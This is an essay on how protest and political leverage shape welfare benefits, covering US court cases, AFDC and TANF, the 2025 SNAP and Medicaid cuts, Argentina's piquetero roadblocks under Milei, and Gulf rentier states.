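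*Goldberg v. Kelly*, in March 1970, required officials to offer a hearing before they stopped a person's aid. The order matters because a family that has lost its only income by mistake cannot wait months for an appeal. Under Robodebt, Australian officials acted first and heard objections afterward.

Two weeks after *Goldberg*, the court ruled on payment levels in *Dandridge v. Williams*. Maryland paid no family more than $250 a month, however many children it had. California supported Maryland in a written argument, warning that other claimants would eventually receive less if judges struck down such limits. The court upheld Maryland's limit, holding that a state needed only a reasonable basis for the rule, such as encouraging people to work, and that judges should not decide how to divide limited public funds among poor people.

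The combined effect was that a state had to give a mother a hearing before ending her payments, but its legislature could vote to reduce everyone's. Nevada lost because Miller had ignored the required procedure. If legislators had openly lowered the monthly grant for all 15,905 recipients, Duncan's lawyers would have had a much weaker case.

### Did unrest enlarge the welfare rolls?

Between 1965 and 1975 the number of people on AFDC rose from about 4.3 million to about 11 million. To explain this growth, Piven and Cloward argued in *Regulating the Poor* (1971) that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder, and contract it when order returns, keeping just enough of the system to push people into badly paid work. Riots broke out in many American cities from 1964, and the rolls grew fastest in the following years.

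Albritton tested this claim in *Social Amelioration through Mass Insurgency* (1979), using the data Piven and Cloward had used. If they were right, disorder and caseload growth should have been positively associated, but Albritton found that the data did not support this. Piven and Cloward disputed his conclusion in *Electoral Instability, Civil Disorder, and Relief Rises* (1979), and Albritton answered in *A Reply to Piven and Cloward* (1979).

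Albritton's result is a serious problem for a simple version of the theory, in which more rioting in a place leads to more relief there, but it is less damaging if the effect was national. A riot in Detroit might frighten Congress or federal officials into loosening the rules for every state, raising caseloads in quiet cities too. Piven and Cloward had also written that the effect of disruption depended on electoral conditions, so one would expect a response mainly where politicians feared losing votes.

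The political scientist Richard Fording later found, in *The Conditional Effect of Violence as a Political Tactic* (1997), that black unrest increased welfare provision, but that the increase depended on the electoral setting. In *The Political Response to Black Insurgency* (2001), he examined why governments responded. One theory is that politicians learn of a grievance through unrest and try to remedy it. Another is that they mainly want order and will use either relief or prison to get it. State data on AFDC rates, imprisonment rates and black political violence in the 1960s and 1970s largely supported the second theory. If it is correct, claimants who win aid through disorder can expect to keep it only while officials fear them, and some of their neighbours may also be jailed.

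"Disruption, Organization, and Reform" (Massad 1980, in *Dissent*) attacked the theory by challenging its account of the 1930s. Relief spending rose across the country from late 1929, by an average of about 250 percent per city in two years, although serious protest was concentrated in a few places. In the town that sociologists called Middletown, relief spending rose by 600 percent in four years without any protest. After the largest demonstrations of the unemployed, in March 1930, spending fell for four months, as it did every spring. Strikes took up more than five times as many working days in 1946 as in 1937, and Congress responded with a law that restricted unions.

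Massad concluded that a government's response depends on who supports the protesters and who opposes them, and that disruption can drive away allies the protesters need. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, whom Massad cites, had argued that people without power protest mainly to win over others who have some. Events in Nevada fit this view well. The claimants' allies included federal officials, priests, the League of Women Voters, and more than 100 lawyers and students who came to help with the lawsuit. But most of these people took an interest only after poor women had organised and protested, so the women's own efforts were partly responsible for the outside support.

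### The guaranteed income that Congress rejected

Piven and Cloward had expected a Democratic president to propose a guaranteed income, but Richard Nixon, a Republican, proposed one in August 1969. His Family Assistance Plan would have paid a family of four with no other income $1,600 a year, plus food stamps, and supplemented low wages. Many adults would have had to accept work or training to receive the full amount.

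The House of Representatives passed the plan in 1970, but the Senate did not. Conservatives disliked its cost and the idea of guaranteeing anyone an income, and some southern politicians feared that people would no longer take the lowest-paid jobs. The NWRO also opposed the plan, because it wanted $5,500 a year for a family of four and objected to the work requirement. Most northern states already paid more than $1,600, but for poor families in the South, Nixon's offer would have been a large increase. A revised version failed in 1972.

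Congress did create a national minimum income that year for people who were old, blind or disabled. Piven, in her 2015 introduction to *The Weight of the Poor*, explains this as an attempt to relieve state and local governments from the pressure of rising welfare rolls while avoiding the "tainted" programme for mothers. On that account, the movement helped to create a crisis, and Congress responded by guaranteeing an income to other people. The choice is easier to explain by deservingness than by disruption or usefulness, since the old and the blind had not staged protests like the movement's occupation of casinos, and had not become more useful as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

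The NWRO was already in decline. Wiley left at the start of 1973, donations dried up, and the organisation went bankrupt in 1975. By then, about two and a half times as many people were receiving AFDC as in the year before the NWRO was founded. Recipients still had the right to a hearing before officials cut off their benefits, but no right to any particular amount of money, and in 1996 Congress abolished the programme.

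## American aid to the poor after the movement

Congress ended AFDC, and with it poor families' legal right to cash aid, in 1996, 21 years after the National Welfare Rights Organization folded. The occupations of casinos and welfare offices were long over by then, so the law is some evidence of how claimants fare once disruption has faded. In 2025 Congress extended rules similar to those in the 1996 law in programmes that serve tens of millions of people, many of whom have jobs.

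### Computers in the welfare office

Virginia Eubanks, who recorded Dorothy's warning about benefit cards, argues in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018) that states began computerising welfare in the 1970s partly in response to the movement's court victories. Officials could no longer turn a mother away because of her private life or stop her aid without offering a hearing, yet many taxpayers wanted them to reduce the number of people on welfare. Computers gave them a way to do this that looked neutral, because an official who closed a case over an unreported wage or a missing form seemed to be enforcing the rules rather than judging the mother.

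The order of events fits this account. Nevada's welfare department compared its claimants with a print-out of earnings in the winter of 1970–71, within a year of *Goldberg v. Kelly*. But states had other reasons to buy computers, since their caseloads had more than doubled in a decade and banks and tax offices were computerising too. Australian officials later automated debt recovery without having lost to a comparable movement. Eubanks's explanation would be stronger if the states that lost the most lawsuits had computerised first, or if officials had recorded that they bought computers because of those defeats. Court defeats plausibly made computers more attractive, but without such evidence it is hard to say by how much.

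### The end of the entitlement

Both parties had turned against unconditional aid before 1996. Fox (1996) observed in *Liberalism, Democratic Citizenship, and Welfare Reform* that liberals and conservatives disagreed about training and childcare but agreed that recipients must work. President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, proposed a two-year limit on cash aid in 1994. Two years later he signed a stricter law, passed by a Republican Congress, that replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF).

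Under AFDC, every family that met its state's rules had a right to aid, and the federal government paid at least half the cost however many families qualified. A state that paid half the cost therefore saved only $50 when it cut $100 of aid. Since 1996 each state has received a block grant, a fixed sum that it can also spend on other services. A state that cuts $100 of cash aid can now use the full $100 elsewhere. States must maintain some spending of their own, but much of that can also go to things other than cash aid.

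The law also set a five-year limit on federally funded cash aid, which some states have shortened, and let states stop payments to parents who did not meet a work requirement. A family that has used up its five years cannot get aid restored through a hearing, as it might if the state had made a mistake about its income.

In 1996, 68 families received cash aid for every 100 in poverty. In 2023 the figure was 21, according to *Congress, States Have Eroded TANF Programs for 30 Years*, a critical review from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The figure varies widely between states. *AFDC and TANF Caseload and Poverty Data*, by Bowden, Azevedo-McCaffrey and Manansala, gives the state figures as two-year averages.

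| Families receiving cash aid per 100 in poverty | 1995–96 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 101 | 64 |
| New York | 79 | 42 |
| Nevada | 71 | 12 |
| Georgia | 82 | 3 |
| Texas | 47 | 2 |

California's first figure exceeds 100 because some families on aid had incomes above the poverty line.

Families who still receive TANF usually get less than their predecessors did. After inflation, benefits have lost value in 43 states since 1996. Thirteen of those states either never raised benefits or cut them, and their benefits have lost at least about 53 percent of their value. In 19 states, a family of three can receive at most a fifth of the poverty line, or about $455 a month. The block grant has stayed at $16.5 billion a year and has lost more than half its value to inflation. CLASP (2026), an anti-poverty organisation, calculates that spending on cash aid fell from nearly $28 billion in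 1997 to $8.4 billion in 2024, in 2025 dollars.

The long gap between the movement's collapse and the 1996 law fits Leicht's "thick veneer" view that support lasts for a time after people lose their leverage. But recipients were unpopular even when the movement was strongest, so something other than the loss of leverage may have finally ended their protection.

### How much the law raised employment

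Single mothers took paid work in unprecedented numbers in the 1990s. The share of them receiving welfare fell from between 30 and 35 percent around 1990 to 10 percent in 2001, according to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that gives the 1996 law a major role in both trends. But the economy was also booming, and in 1993 Congress had expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages and pays nothing to parents without earnings.

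Economists at first attributed more of the rise in single mothers' employment to the tax credit than to welfare reform. Meyer and Rosenbaum (2001), in *Welfare, the Earned Income Tax Credit, and the Labor Supply of Single Mothers*, attributed a large share of the rise between 1984 and 1996 to the credit and other tax changes, and smaller shares to cuts in welfare. Their study period ended as Congress was passing the federal welfare law, although some states had already begun trying similar rules.

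Kleven (2019), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, examined every state and federal expansion of the earned income tax credit and found that only the one in 1993 coincided with a large rise in employment. Mothers with two or more children gained most from that expansion, so earlier researchers had compared them with mothers of one child. But the mothers with larger families were also more exposed to welfare reform. Before the reform began, about 26 percent of them were on welfare and not working, against 13 percent of mothers with one child, according to Brookings' *Rethinking the 1990s EITC success story*. Allowing for this difference removes the credit's apparent effect on employment in four influential studies.

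Kleven then compared mothers by the age of their youngest child. Before the reform, mothers of babies were the most likely to receive welfare, and their enrolment later fell from 50 percent to 10 percent, as Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs* (2019) reports. Mothers with older children responded less, as expected if welfare reform caused the rise in work, and those with the oldest children did not respond at all. This is good evidence that reform pushed many mothers into jobs, though it does not separate the effect of the work requirements from that of the time limits.

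Randomised trials from the 1990s isolated the effect of the work requirements on employment, which tended to fade. Trisi (2026), in *Thirty Years of Evidence Show TANF Policies Reduced Access to Cash Assistance*, summarises 11 local programmes that required some families to work and exempted others. Employment rose in eight of the 11 during the first two years. By the fifth year, exempt parents in five of those eight were at least as likely to have jobs as those required to work. On average the programmes reduced poverty by 2.1 percentage points but increased deep poverty, meaning an income below half the poverty line, by 2.9 points.

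Harvard Magazine's *Understanding Welfare Reform* (2004) is more favourable, concluding that the reform did not increase material hardship among single mothers and may have reduced it. It credits the wider package of policies, including the tax credit and a higher minimum wage. The two findings are compatible if many mothers gained a little while a smaller group lost almost everything. In 1996, more families were on AFDC than there were single mothers without jobs. In 2025, by Trisi's figures, 2.8 million single mothers did no paid work, and just under 1 million families received TANF at any point in the year.

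Congress passed the reform, which cut this aid, partly to make mothers work. That is some evidence against the idea that governments neglect people whose work they do not want. But the jobs gave these mothers little leverage as workers, because a mother with no other income cannot refuse a bad job or risk a strike as easily as one who can fall back on welfare.

### Work rules for food aid and health insurance

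Food stamps, which Ruby Duncan's group fought to bring to Nevada, later became the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). It helps people on low incomes buy groceries, whether or not they have children. Medicaid, which the states run jointly with the federal government, provides health insurance to people on low incomes.

President Donald Trump signed a law on 4 July 2025 that cut SNAP and Medicaid. Kosec and Mo (2026), in *Shrinking Welfare in the United States Will Bring Political and Social Consequences*, describe it as favouring tax cuts, defence and border spending, and moving costs onto the states. The law extended SNAP's work requirement, which already applied to some adults without children, to healthy people aged 55 to 64 and to those caring for children aged 14 to 17. Mulvihill (2026), in *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, reports that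 SNAP participation fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their difficulty applying the new rules.

Medicaid's new work requirement applies to adults covered by the expansion that 40 states adopted. Nearly 20 million people, or one American in 17, had this coverage in 2025. They must work or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month or study at least half-time, unless they are over 64, care for a child under 14 or are too frail to work. States will check eligibility twice a year instead of once. Supporters expect the changes to save $300 billion over ten years and to stop people from getting benefits they do not deserve.

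Nebraska began early, in May 2026, and its first results suggest that paperwork may be a bigger obstacle than the work requirement itself. More than nine in ten of the people due for renewal in July and August qualified, most because the state could find their wages in its own databases. The state refused to renew coverage for 533 others, of whom 43 had failed the work test and 490 had not sent in the information. Some of the 490 may have had no job, but nobody knows how many. Morgan Henderson, an economist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, found that new enrollment was about 25 percent lower than expected, although applications had not fallen as much. Henderson suspects that applications were taking longer to process because Nebraska had added checks but no staff.

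### The missed payments of November 2025

Everyone on SNAP, about 42 million people or one American in eight, faced a more sudden loss in the autumn of 2025. The federal government shut down on 1 October because Congress had not agreed on funding, and the Department of Agriculture announced that it would pay no SNAP benefits for November. The department held a reserve that could have covered roughly half of the month's cost, but it argued that the law did not allow this use.

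States and courts acted before Congress did. Virginia, New Mexico and a few other states put their own money on residents' benefit cards. About half the states sued the administration in Massachusetts, while cities, charities and unions sued in Rhode Island. On 31 October the judges in both cases ruled against the administration, which agreed three days later to make partial payments. On 6 November the Rhode Island judge ordered it to pay in full, and several states issued full benefits the next day. That night the Supreme Court paused the order, and the administration told the states to undo the payments. Congress restored full benefits nationwide on 12 November by passing a bill that ended the shutdown and funded SNAP until the following autumn.

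SNAP recipients were not solely responsible for this. Congress was also under pressure from air traffic controllers, whose work gave them a great deal of leverage. They were working without pay, many were staying at home, and the government had ordered airlines to cut flights. Senate Democrats, the recipients' usual allies, did not put food aid first, since they had refused to fund the government unless it extended subsidies for private health insurance.

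### The cuts and the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after campaigning against the Medicaid cuts and the loss of the insurance subsidies. Voters preferred them to Republicans on health care by 49 to 30 percent, according to *Midterm Voters Give Democrats a Big Advantage to Handle Health Care*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. More than half said the administration's policies had made their own health costs worse, and 82 percent of that group voted for Democratic House candidates. KFF concludes only that the party's message on costs "may have contributed" to its gains.

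Many of those voters were probably thinking of private insurance, since the subsidies had expired too. They also had other grievances. In the exit poll described in *Why Republicans Lost the 2026 Midterms* (Geraghty, 2026), 74 percent called the war in Iran a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 66 percent said tariffs had hurt the economy. CBS News (2026) stresses inflation and household finances. Republicans may have lost votes because of the cuts to aid, but these polls cannot isolate that effect.

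Work requirements had considerable support. In a June poll by Axios (2026) and Ipsos, almost four in ten people said they would be more likely to back a candidate who wanted SNAP or Medicaid recipients to prove that they work. Yet Fierce Healthcare's *Healthcare affordability, fraud are key issues for voters heading into 2026 midterms* reports that more than seven in ten voters put getting care to eligible people ahead of preventing fraud in Medicaid. A voter can support work requirements and still object when eligible people lose coverage because of a form.

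Ten days after the election, the administration told states they could wait until 1 July 2027 to remove anyone from Medicaid under the new requirement, according to ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026). States must still start checking compliance in January, and they have until 11 December to decide whether to use the extra time. By the end of November, about a dozen had said they would, while Iowa planned to start on 1 December. A federal court in Boston has also ruled that the requirement should not apply to medically frail people, which leaves states unsure whom to exempt.

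House Democrats plan early votes to strengthen Medicaid. Freking (2026), in *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare*, reports that they will hold more than 250 of the 435 seats, but that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and that on election night Trump posted a picture of a "VETO" hat. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House if every member votes.

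### Whether size protects a programme

SNAP and Medicaid have stronger defenders than AFDC had. States, cities and unions sued over the SNAP suspension before anyone missed a payment. A major party has made Medicaid a priority for the new Congress, whereas no Congress has raised the TANF block grant in 30 years. Recipients also have allies with money, because grocers and hospitals lose income when these programmes shrink.

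Even so, Congress passed the 2025 cuts when SNAP covered one American in eight, and by August 2026 it covered closer to one in ten. Legislators exempted most old people, young children and disabled people from the work rules and aimed them at adults whom voters expect to have jobs, so they did not have to confront all the recipients at once. Those adults will lose Medicaid at different times, as their renewals come up, and some may assume that they alone made a mistake, as many of Robodebt's victims did. A programme's size therefore seems to protect the programme from abolition or a general stoppage better than it protects a particular group of recipients.

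Cuts may also make recipients less likely to vote, even though they depend on their votes to protect their benefits. Kosec and Mo report that receiving benefits tends to raise turnout, especially among vulnerable people, and that losing them tends to lower it. People often credit or blame the officials who run a programme rather than those who fund it. Someone in Arizona who loses food aid may blame the state office that mishandled the case instead of the members of Congress who wrote the rule.

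## Argentina's unemployed and the roadblock

Americans defended food aid in 2025 through courts, state governments and elections, whereas unemployed people in Argentina have defended their benefits since 1996 by blocking roads. The roadblocks began in towns that had lost their main employer, and governments of several parties responded by giving the protesters places on public work programmes. Since December 2023, President Javier Milei's government has bypassed the organisations that led the roadblocks, tightened the policing of protest and threatened to stop the benefits of people who take part.

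### From the oil towns to the suburbs

For decades after the Second World War, unemployment in Argentina was 4 or 5 percent. It tripled in the 1990s, when President Carlos Menem sold state companies and opened the economy to imports. Menem belonged to the Peronist party, which the trade unions had long supported, and the largest unions mostly refrained from protest in return for concessions to themselves and their members. *In the Shadow of the Neoliberal Reforms* (Torre 2016) shows that these unions did very little for people who had lost their jobs. In 1996, about 5 percent of the unemployed received unemployment insurance.

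The first large roadblocks took place in towns built around the oil company YPF, which had laid off much of its workforce after it was privatised in 1992. In June 1996 people in Cutral-Có and Plaza Huincul, in the southern province of Neuquén, blocked the national highway because the governor had suspended plans for a fertiliser plant. Up to 20,000 people, including shopkeepers and business owners, took part over seven days, and the governor came to the road to negotiate. The help he promised the unemployed was slow to arrive, so they blocked the road again ten months later. One person died when police tried to clear it. About 10,000 people then forced the police back, and the settlement included 1,500 places on the Plan Trabajar, a new federal programme of temporary public work. In May 1997 protesters in the northern province of Salta won 4,000 more places after a week-long blockade.

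Unemployed Argentines had no work to withhold, but they could block a road and hold up goods and travelers until officials offered them something. This was close to a strike, and the protesters called themselves *piqueteros*, after the pickets that strikers set up at factory gates.

The idea soon reached Greater Buenos Aires, the suburbs around the capital, where a third of Argentines live. An organiser there recalled telling a mayor, "You give us Trabajar subsidies or we will block the road", and the mayor gave in before they blocked it.

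Organising was harder in the suburbs than in the oil towns. Some of the unemployed had lost factory jobs, while others had only ever done casual work, so they had no single employer or decision to blame. Many also relied on Peronist party brokers, who handed out food and medicine in exchange for political support. The first organisers were activists who had led land occupations in the 1980s. In La Matanza, a poor district of 1.3 million people, they included Luis D'Elía, a teacher from the Catholic left, and Juan Carlos Alderete, a Maoist and former factory delegate.

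Their largest blockades came after a new president, Fernando de la Rúa, cut the Plan Trabajar from about 105,000 places to 50,000. In June 2000 the two organisations closed Route 3, the main road through La Matanza, for six days, until the government agreed to restore the district's places. It did not keep its word, so they closed the road again in November, and about 3,000 people camped beside it with their children, soup kitchens and medics. A third blockade, in May 2001, lasted sixteen days and won still more places.

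The unemployed had help winning these concessions. In November 2000 the government put off negotiating until the truck drivers' union and others threatened a general strike, which could have stopped deliveries across the country rather than on one road. Local Peronist bosses also supported the blockade, because the cuts had left them with fewer places to hand out.

### Registers and points

The organisations never won enough places for all their members, so they ranked them by attendance at protests. Activists walked along the picket lines with lists, and members who had joined more protests had a better chance of a place. Without such a rule, a member could stay at home, let others block the road and still hope to benefit. As one leader in La Matanza put it, "He who wants fish must get wet." The organisations did excuse a few absences and make exceptions for people in extreme need.

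De la Rúa unintentionally strengthened this system. His government wanted to weaken the Peronist mayors, who had controlled most of the programme places in the suburbs, so it let non-governmental organisations propose work projects and receive places directly. The piqueteros registered as such organisations, which allowed them to select recipients, run the bakeries, sewing workshops and vegetable gardens where recipients worked their required hours, and report to the state on who had taken part. They also collected small sums from recipients to pay for their own activities.

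After the economy collapsed at the end of 2001, a new programme for unemployed heads of household reached two million homes within a year. Organisations of the unemployed distributed roughly 10 percent of the payments, and governors and mayors handled the rest. The organisations' share grew later, partly under a conservative president, Mauricio Macri. *Undoing Social Policy* (Logiudice and Patroni, 2026) reports that the number of subsidised work places doubled to 551,000 between 2015 and 2019, and that the organisations managed most of them. By 2023 about 1.3 million people were on the main work programme.

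One objection is that leaders who decide who gets paid can demand political service in return. A mother with no other income could not easily refuse to join a march. Party brokers had treated recipients similarly, requiring some to attend rallies and, in some suburbs, keeping a third of the payment. Logiudice and Patroni complain that critics have used the charge of "clientelism", or trading benefits for political support, to belittle poor people's politics. They may be right, but a recipient who is afraid of losing her place is still under pressure to comply.

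But the leaders' power had limits. The anthropologist Julieta Quirós, whose fieldwork Torre describes, found that people put their names on one organisation's waiting list and tried another if the first did not get them a benefit. Many said that they were "with the piqueteros" rather than piqueteros themselves. Leaders also had little influence over how people voted. Alderete's organisation called for abstention in the 2003 election, but turnout rose. Two small left-wing parties won 2.45 and 0.84 percent of the vote for the legislature in Buenos Aires province. The organisations could bring people who needed a benefit to a roadblock, but most of those people kept supporting the Peronists.

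### Did provinces with more roadblocks get more help?

When officials ended a blockade by granting 1,500 places, the protest had fairly clearly worked. Two political scientists compared Argentina's 23 provinces and the city of Buenos Aires to see whether such protests worked more generally.

Giraudy (2007), in *The Distributive Politics of Emergency Employment Programs in Argentina (1993-2002)*, covered all the federal emergency work programmes, which grew from about 26,000 recipients to 1.4 million over the decade. For each year, she compared the share of a province's population on these programmes with the number of roadblocks there. Her model also allowed for:

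- unemployment in the province the year before;
- the party of the president and of the governor;
- presidential election years;
- the economic crisis of 2002;
- the extra seats that small provinces have in Congress.

Provinces with more roadblocks had more people on the programmes. Her estimates imply that in a province of a million people, each additional roadblock in a year was associated with about 12 to 19 more recipients. Presidential elections had no effect on the number of recipients, which counts against the common view that governments handed out places mainly to win votes.

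Lodola (2003), in *Popular Mobilization and Geographic Distributive Paths*, tested Piven and Cloward's claim that disruption wins relief. He analyzed how much Plan Trabajar money each province received, treating each year from 1996 to 2001 separately and controlling for population, unemployment, the party in control of local government, and the province's contribution to the president's bloc in Congress. From 1996 to 1999 he found no sign that protest attracted money, which went instead to provinces with high unemployment. In 2000 and 2001 unemployment no longer made a measurable difference, but each additional protest was associated with about 63,000 more pesos in 2000 and 40,000 more in 2001 (a peso was then worth a dollar).

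But the effect of protest disappeared in both years when Lodola left out Buenos Aires province. This may be because the blockades that mattered were those of Route 3 in La Matanza, which is in that province. Another possible explanation is that federal officials would eventually have raised the province's share of the programme's money even if nobody had blocked a road. The province had about 47 percent of the country's unemployed but had been receiving only 7.5 percent of the money, because it had a large social fund of its own.

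Both studies also compared protests and programmes within the same year, so it is hard to tell which came first. Places on a programme helped the organisations recruit members, who then had to protest to keep their places. Programmes leading to roadblocks may therefore explain some of the association. The settlements and the statistics together make it likely that roadblocks brought more help to Buenos Aires province. The evidence for an effect across the country is weaker, because Giraudy did not report whether her result holds without that province.

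### The first decline

The piqueteros had already lost much of their strength between 2003 and 2007, without any threat to their benefits. The economy recovered, and unemployment fell from over 20 percent in 2002 to 8.5 percent in 2007. Many people left the work programmes for better-paid casual jobs, often in construction. President Néstor Kirchner, another Peronist, gave government posts to friendly piquetero leaders, including D'Elía, who became an under-secretary for housing.

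Kirchner at first told the police not to use force against protesters, and most of the public approved. In July 2004 a small group stoned the city legislature in Buenos Aires and damaged its doors. In a poll afterwards, nearly two-thirds of respondents opposed the policy of restraint. By 2005 the police no longer let protesters completely block the roads into the capital. The government let marches go ahead but refused to negotiate, so people gained little by attending.

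Torre explains this with Michael Lipsky's point that such protests depend on winning allies. Frequent roadblocks instead alienated the middle class of Buenos Aires by disrupting their travel.

In 2009 the government introduced a universal child allowance, a monthly payment for the children of unemployed and informal workers. Parents had to show that their children attended school and had health checks, but they did not have to work for the money or go through an organisation to get it. The organisations nevertheless recovered as the economy slowed after 2009, and regained influence through the work programmes.

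### "Whoever blocks a road is not paid"

Milei, a libertarian economist, took office in December 2023 with the slogan that whoever blocks a road is not paid. Within days his security ministry issued what became known as the anti-picket protocol. It allows federal forces to act against protests without a court order, and encourages them to record the demonstrators, organisations and vehicles involved. In 2024 new regulations allowed the government to remove people who take part in such protests from social programmes.

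According to Logiudice and Patroni, the government also froze the payment to 1.27 million people on the main work programme while prices were rising fast. It dropped the work requirement and ended the organisations' role. It then split the programme in two, one part for people it considered able to work and one for those over 50 or with several children. Spending on the first part fell by 61 percent in 2024, adjusted for inflation.

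The child allowance rose by 48 percent after inflation in the same year. In November 2023 the work programme paid four times as much as the allowance, but a year later the allowance paid 16 percent more than the programme. By April 2025 the allowance had 4.1 million beneficiaries.

Milei's government defends these changes on two grounds. The first is that roadblocks restrict free movement. They delay people who have no say over benefits, and some of them lose a day's pay. Argentine courts and the public had argued for years over whether the right to protest includes the right to stop traffic, and by the end of 2004 opinion had turned against the protesters. The second is that the organisations were exploiting the people they claimed to represent. Milei called their leaders "managers of poverty" and promised to end the business of intermediaries. The attendance registers are good evidence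 that recipients were under pressure.

Under the old system, a recipient could lose her place for staying away from a roadblock. Paying people directly deals with that pressure, since an organisation cannot threaten to withdraw a payment it does not control. Under the new system, she can also lose her benefit for going to a roadblock, but direct payment does not require that rule.

The rule has to be justified by free movement instead, but it punishes only some of the people who block a road. A lorry driver and an unemployed cleaner may stand at the same barricade, but only the cleaner has a benefit to lose. Victorian England similarly took the vote from men on poor relief but not from their neighbours.

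It is unclear how many people have lost benefits for protesting. Logiudice and Patroni interviewed 26 members and leaders of three organisations in 2025. They describe the government's power to remove demonstrators but give no total or individual cases.

In a related dispute, the government stopped sending food to community kitchens, many of them run by the organisations. The organisations sued and won, but the government repeatedly failed to obey the rulings. Australian officials, by contrast, abandoned income averaging when the Federal Court was about to rule on it.

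### Cameras at the protest

Officials have to identify people who block a road before they can stop their benefits. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) describes several new ways to do this. The government has adopted a protocol that lets investigators use facial recognition on recorded images after an event. It has also created an Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security Unit, whose work includes facial recognition, monitoring the internet and trying to predict crime. No outside body has the specific task of supervising the unit.

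In 2024 and 2025 the security ministry spent at least $1.2 million on surveillance technology. It bought drones, software for collecting information from social media, and a licence for Clearview AI, which matches faces against a vast collection of photographs from the internet. The Buenos Aires city government was expanding its network of street cameras at the same time.

Observers from the Comisión Provincial por la Memoria, a public human rights body in Buenos Aires province, attended 127 protests during the first two years of Milei's government. At 88 of them, they saw police filming or people in plain clothes who seemed to be collecting intelligence (*Monitoreo de la represión de las fuerzas de seguridad*, 2025).

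The rules, purchases and filming are well documented, and Amnesty International says the government has built databases of demonstrators. None of this proves that officials have used facial recognition to identify someone at a roadblock and then stopped that person's benefit. They appear to have the means to do it, and many protesters fear they will.

That fear can keep people from protesting whether or not it is justified. Amnesty International interviewed 21 people, including activists, journalists and pensioners, and some said they now went to fewer demonstrations because they feared violence or being identified later. That is too few interviews to show how common this is among claimants. Logiudice and Patroni heard of similar fears in organisations of the unemployed, where many members are migrants who also risk deportation.

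### Why there are fewer protests

Logiudice and Patroni report that protest has declined under Milei, but it is hard to say by how much. The count that Giraudy used rose from 140 roadblocks in 1997 to 1,609 in 2002. Neither Logiudice and Patroni nor the Comisión Provincial por la Memoria gives a comparable series for recent years. The Comisión counted only the protests it monitored, 60 in Milei's first year and 79 in the second. Nearly all were in the capital, and many were not roadblocks.

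New jobs helped end the protests of the 2000s, but they cannot explain this decline, because unemployment and informal work have risen under Milei.

Policing has made protest more dangerous. By the Comisión's count, police used force at 28 percent of the protests it monitored in the first year and 43 percent in the second, and 2,585 people were hurt over the two years. But police applied the anti-picket protocol almost only in the city of Buenos Aires. If policing were the main cause of the fall in roadblocks, they should have fallen much further there than in the rest of the country. A count by province would show whether they did.

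Pensioners have gathered every week to demand higher pensions, although at least 155 older people were injured at the protests the Comisión monitored in 2025. Their persistence is a reason to doubt that force alone ends protest. No organisation could reward them for coming or strike them off a list for staying away. The piqueteros had relied on such rewards to bring out large numbers, and could no longer offer them when the government began to manage the work programme itself.

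Macri had also tried to loosen the organisations' hold on their members by replacing the work requirement with training. The change failed, perhaps because the organisations still helped to run the programmes and the government still negotiated with them. Milei's government ended both arrangements. As in 2005, people had less reason to block a road once officials stopped offering anything to reopen it.

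The threat to withdraw benefits probably added to this, even if officials have seldom carried it out, because a family with no savings cannot risk one missed payment. But inflation was eroding the frozen work payment, so recipients had less to lose each month. The effect of the threat is hard to separate from the effects of the other changes because they all came at almost the same time.

Public weariness mattered mainly because it made all these measures politically safer. By 2023 roadblocks had caused wide discontent, including among some poor people who received nothing from the work programmes. Kirchner had changed his policing after the polls turned, whereas Milei was elected after promising to be tough. Removing the organisations' role in benefits probably did most to keep people off the roads, and policing and the threat to benefits probably discouraged many who might still have come.

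The government raised the child allowance even after the organisations of the unemployed had become weak. Sympathy for children may be part of the reason, but sympathy did not protect other groups that the public usually considers deserving. Pensions lost at least 15 percent of their real value in 2024, and the government found a way to withdraw disability pensions from 500,000 people. Cost explains the difference better, because the child allowance takes up a small part of the budget and pensions a very large one.

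Milei has said that the social catastrophe his opponents predicted did not happen because the child allowance and a food card together covered 99 percent of a basic food basket. Logiudice and Patroni conclude that the government raised these payments to prevent unrest. If they are right, poor families still benefit from the government's fear of disruption even though they protest less, and the allowance will be less secure if that fear fades.

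## Gulf monarchies that support citizens they do not need

Milei's government in Argentina seems to have raised one benefit partly because it feared unrest. The monarchies of the Persian Gulf have supported their citizens far more generously and for much longer, although they rely on foreigners for most private-sector work and none of them yet taxes wages. Once the oil money arrived, they gave citizens free health care, help with housing and government jobs. But rulers decide who counts as a citizen, and since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people.

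### Governments that pay out instead of taxing

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. He used it for states that receive large payments directly from foreign companies, individuals or governments. Oil was the clearest example because the industry had little connection with the rest of the economy. At the end of the essay, Mahdavy observed that a government able to grow without taxing its citizens is independent of them and has more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce opponents. Smith and Waldner describe in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* how later writers built on this remark.

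In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that only a few people in a rentier state help produce its income, while most distribute or spend it. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, contrasted "production states" with "allocation states". A production state is funded by taxes, so it needs an economy it can tax. An allocation state mainly hands out money from abroad. Its citizens pay little tax, so they have less reason to demand a say over taxation. Writers of the period summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

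The theory therefore predicts that citizens of oil states will lack political power, but not that they will be poor. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, suggests that a ruler might use oil money to keep a population quiet by holding taxes low, spending heavily on patronage, preventing independent groups from forming, or paying for a larger security force. Patronage requires spending money on people, whereas Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" predicts cuts to such spending.

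Before oil, Kuwait's merchants supplied much of the ruler's income and expected him to consult them. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. Kuwait's merchants lost political influence once the ruler no longer depended on their taxes, but many grew rich on government contracts.

Some specialists doubt that taxes have much to do with representation in the Middle East. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found that harsh taxation there had produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but little pressure for democracy.
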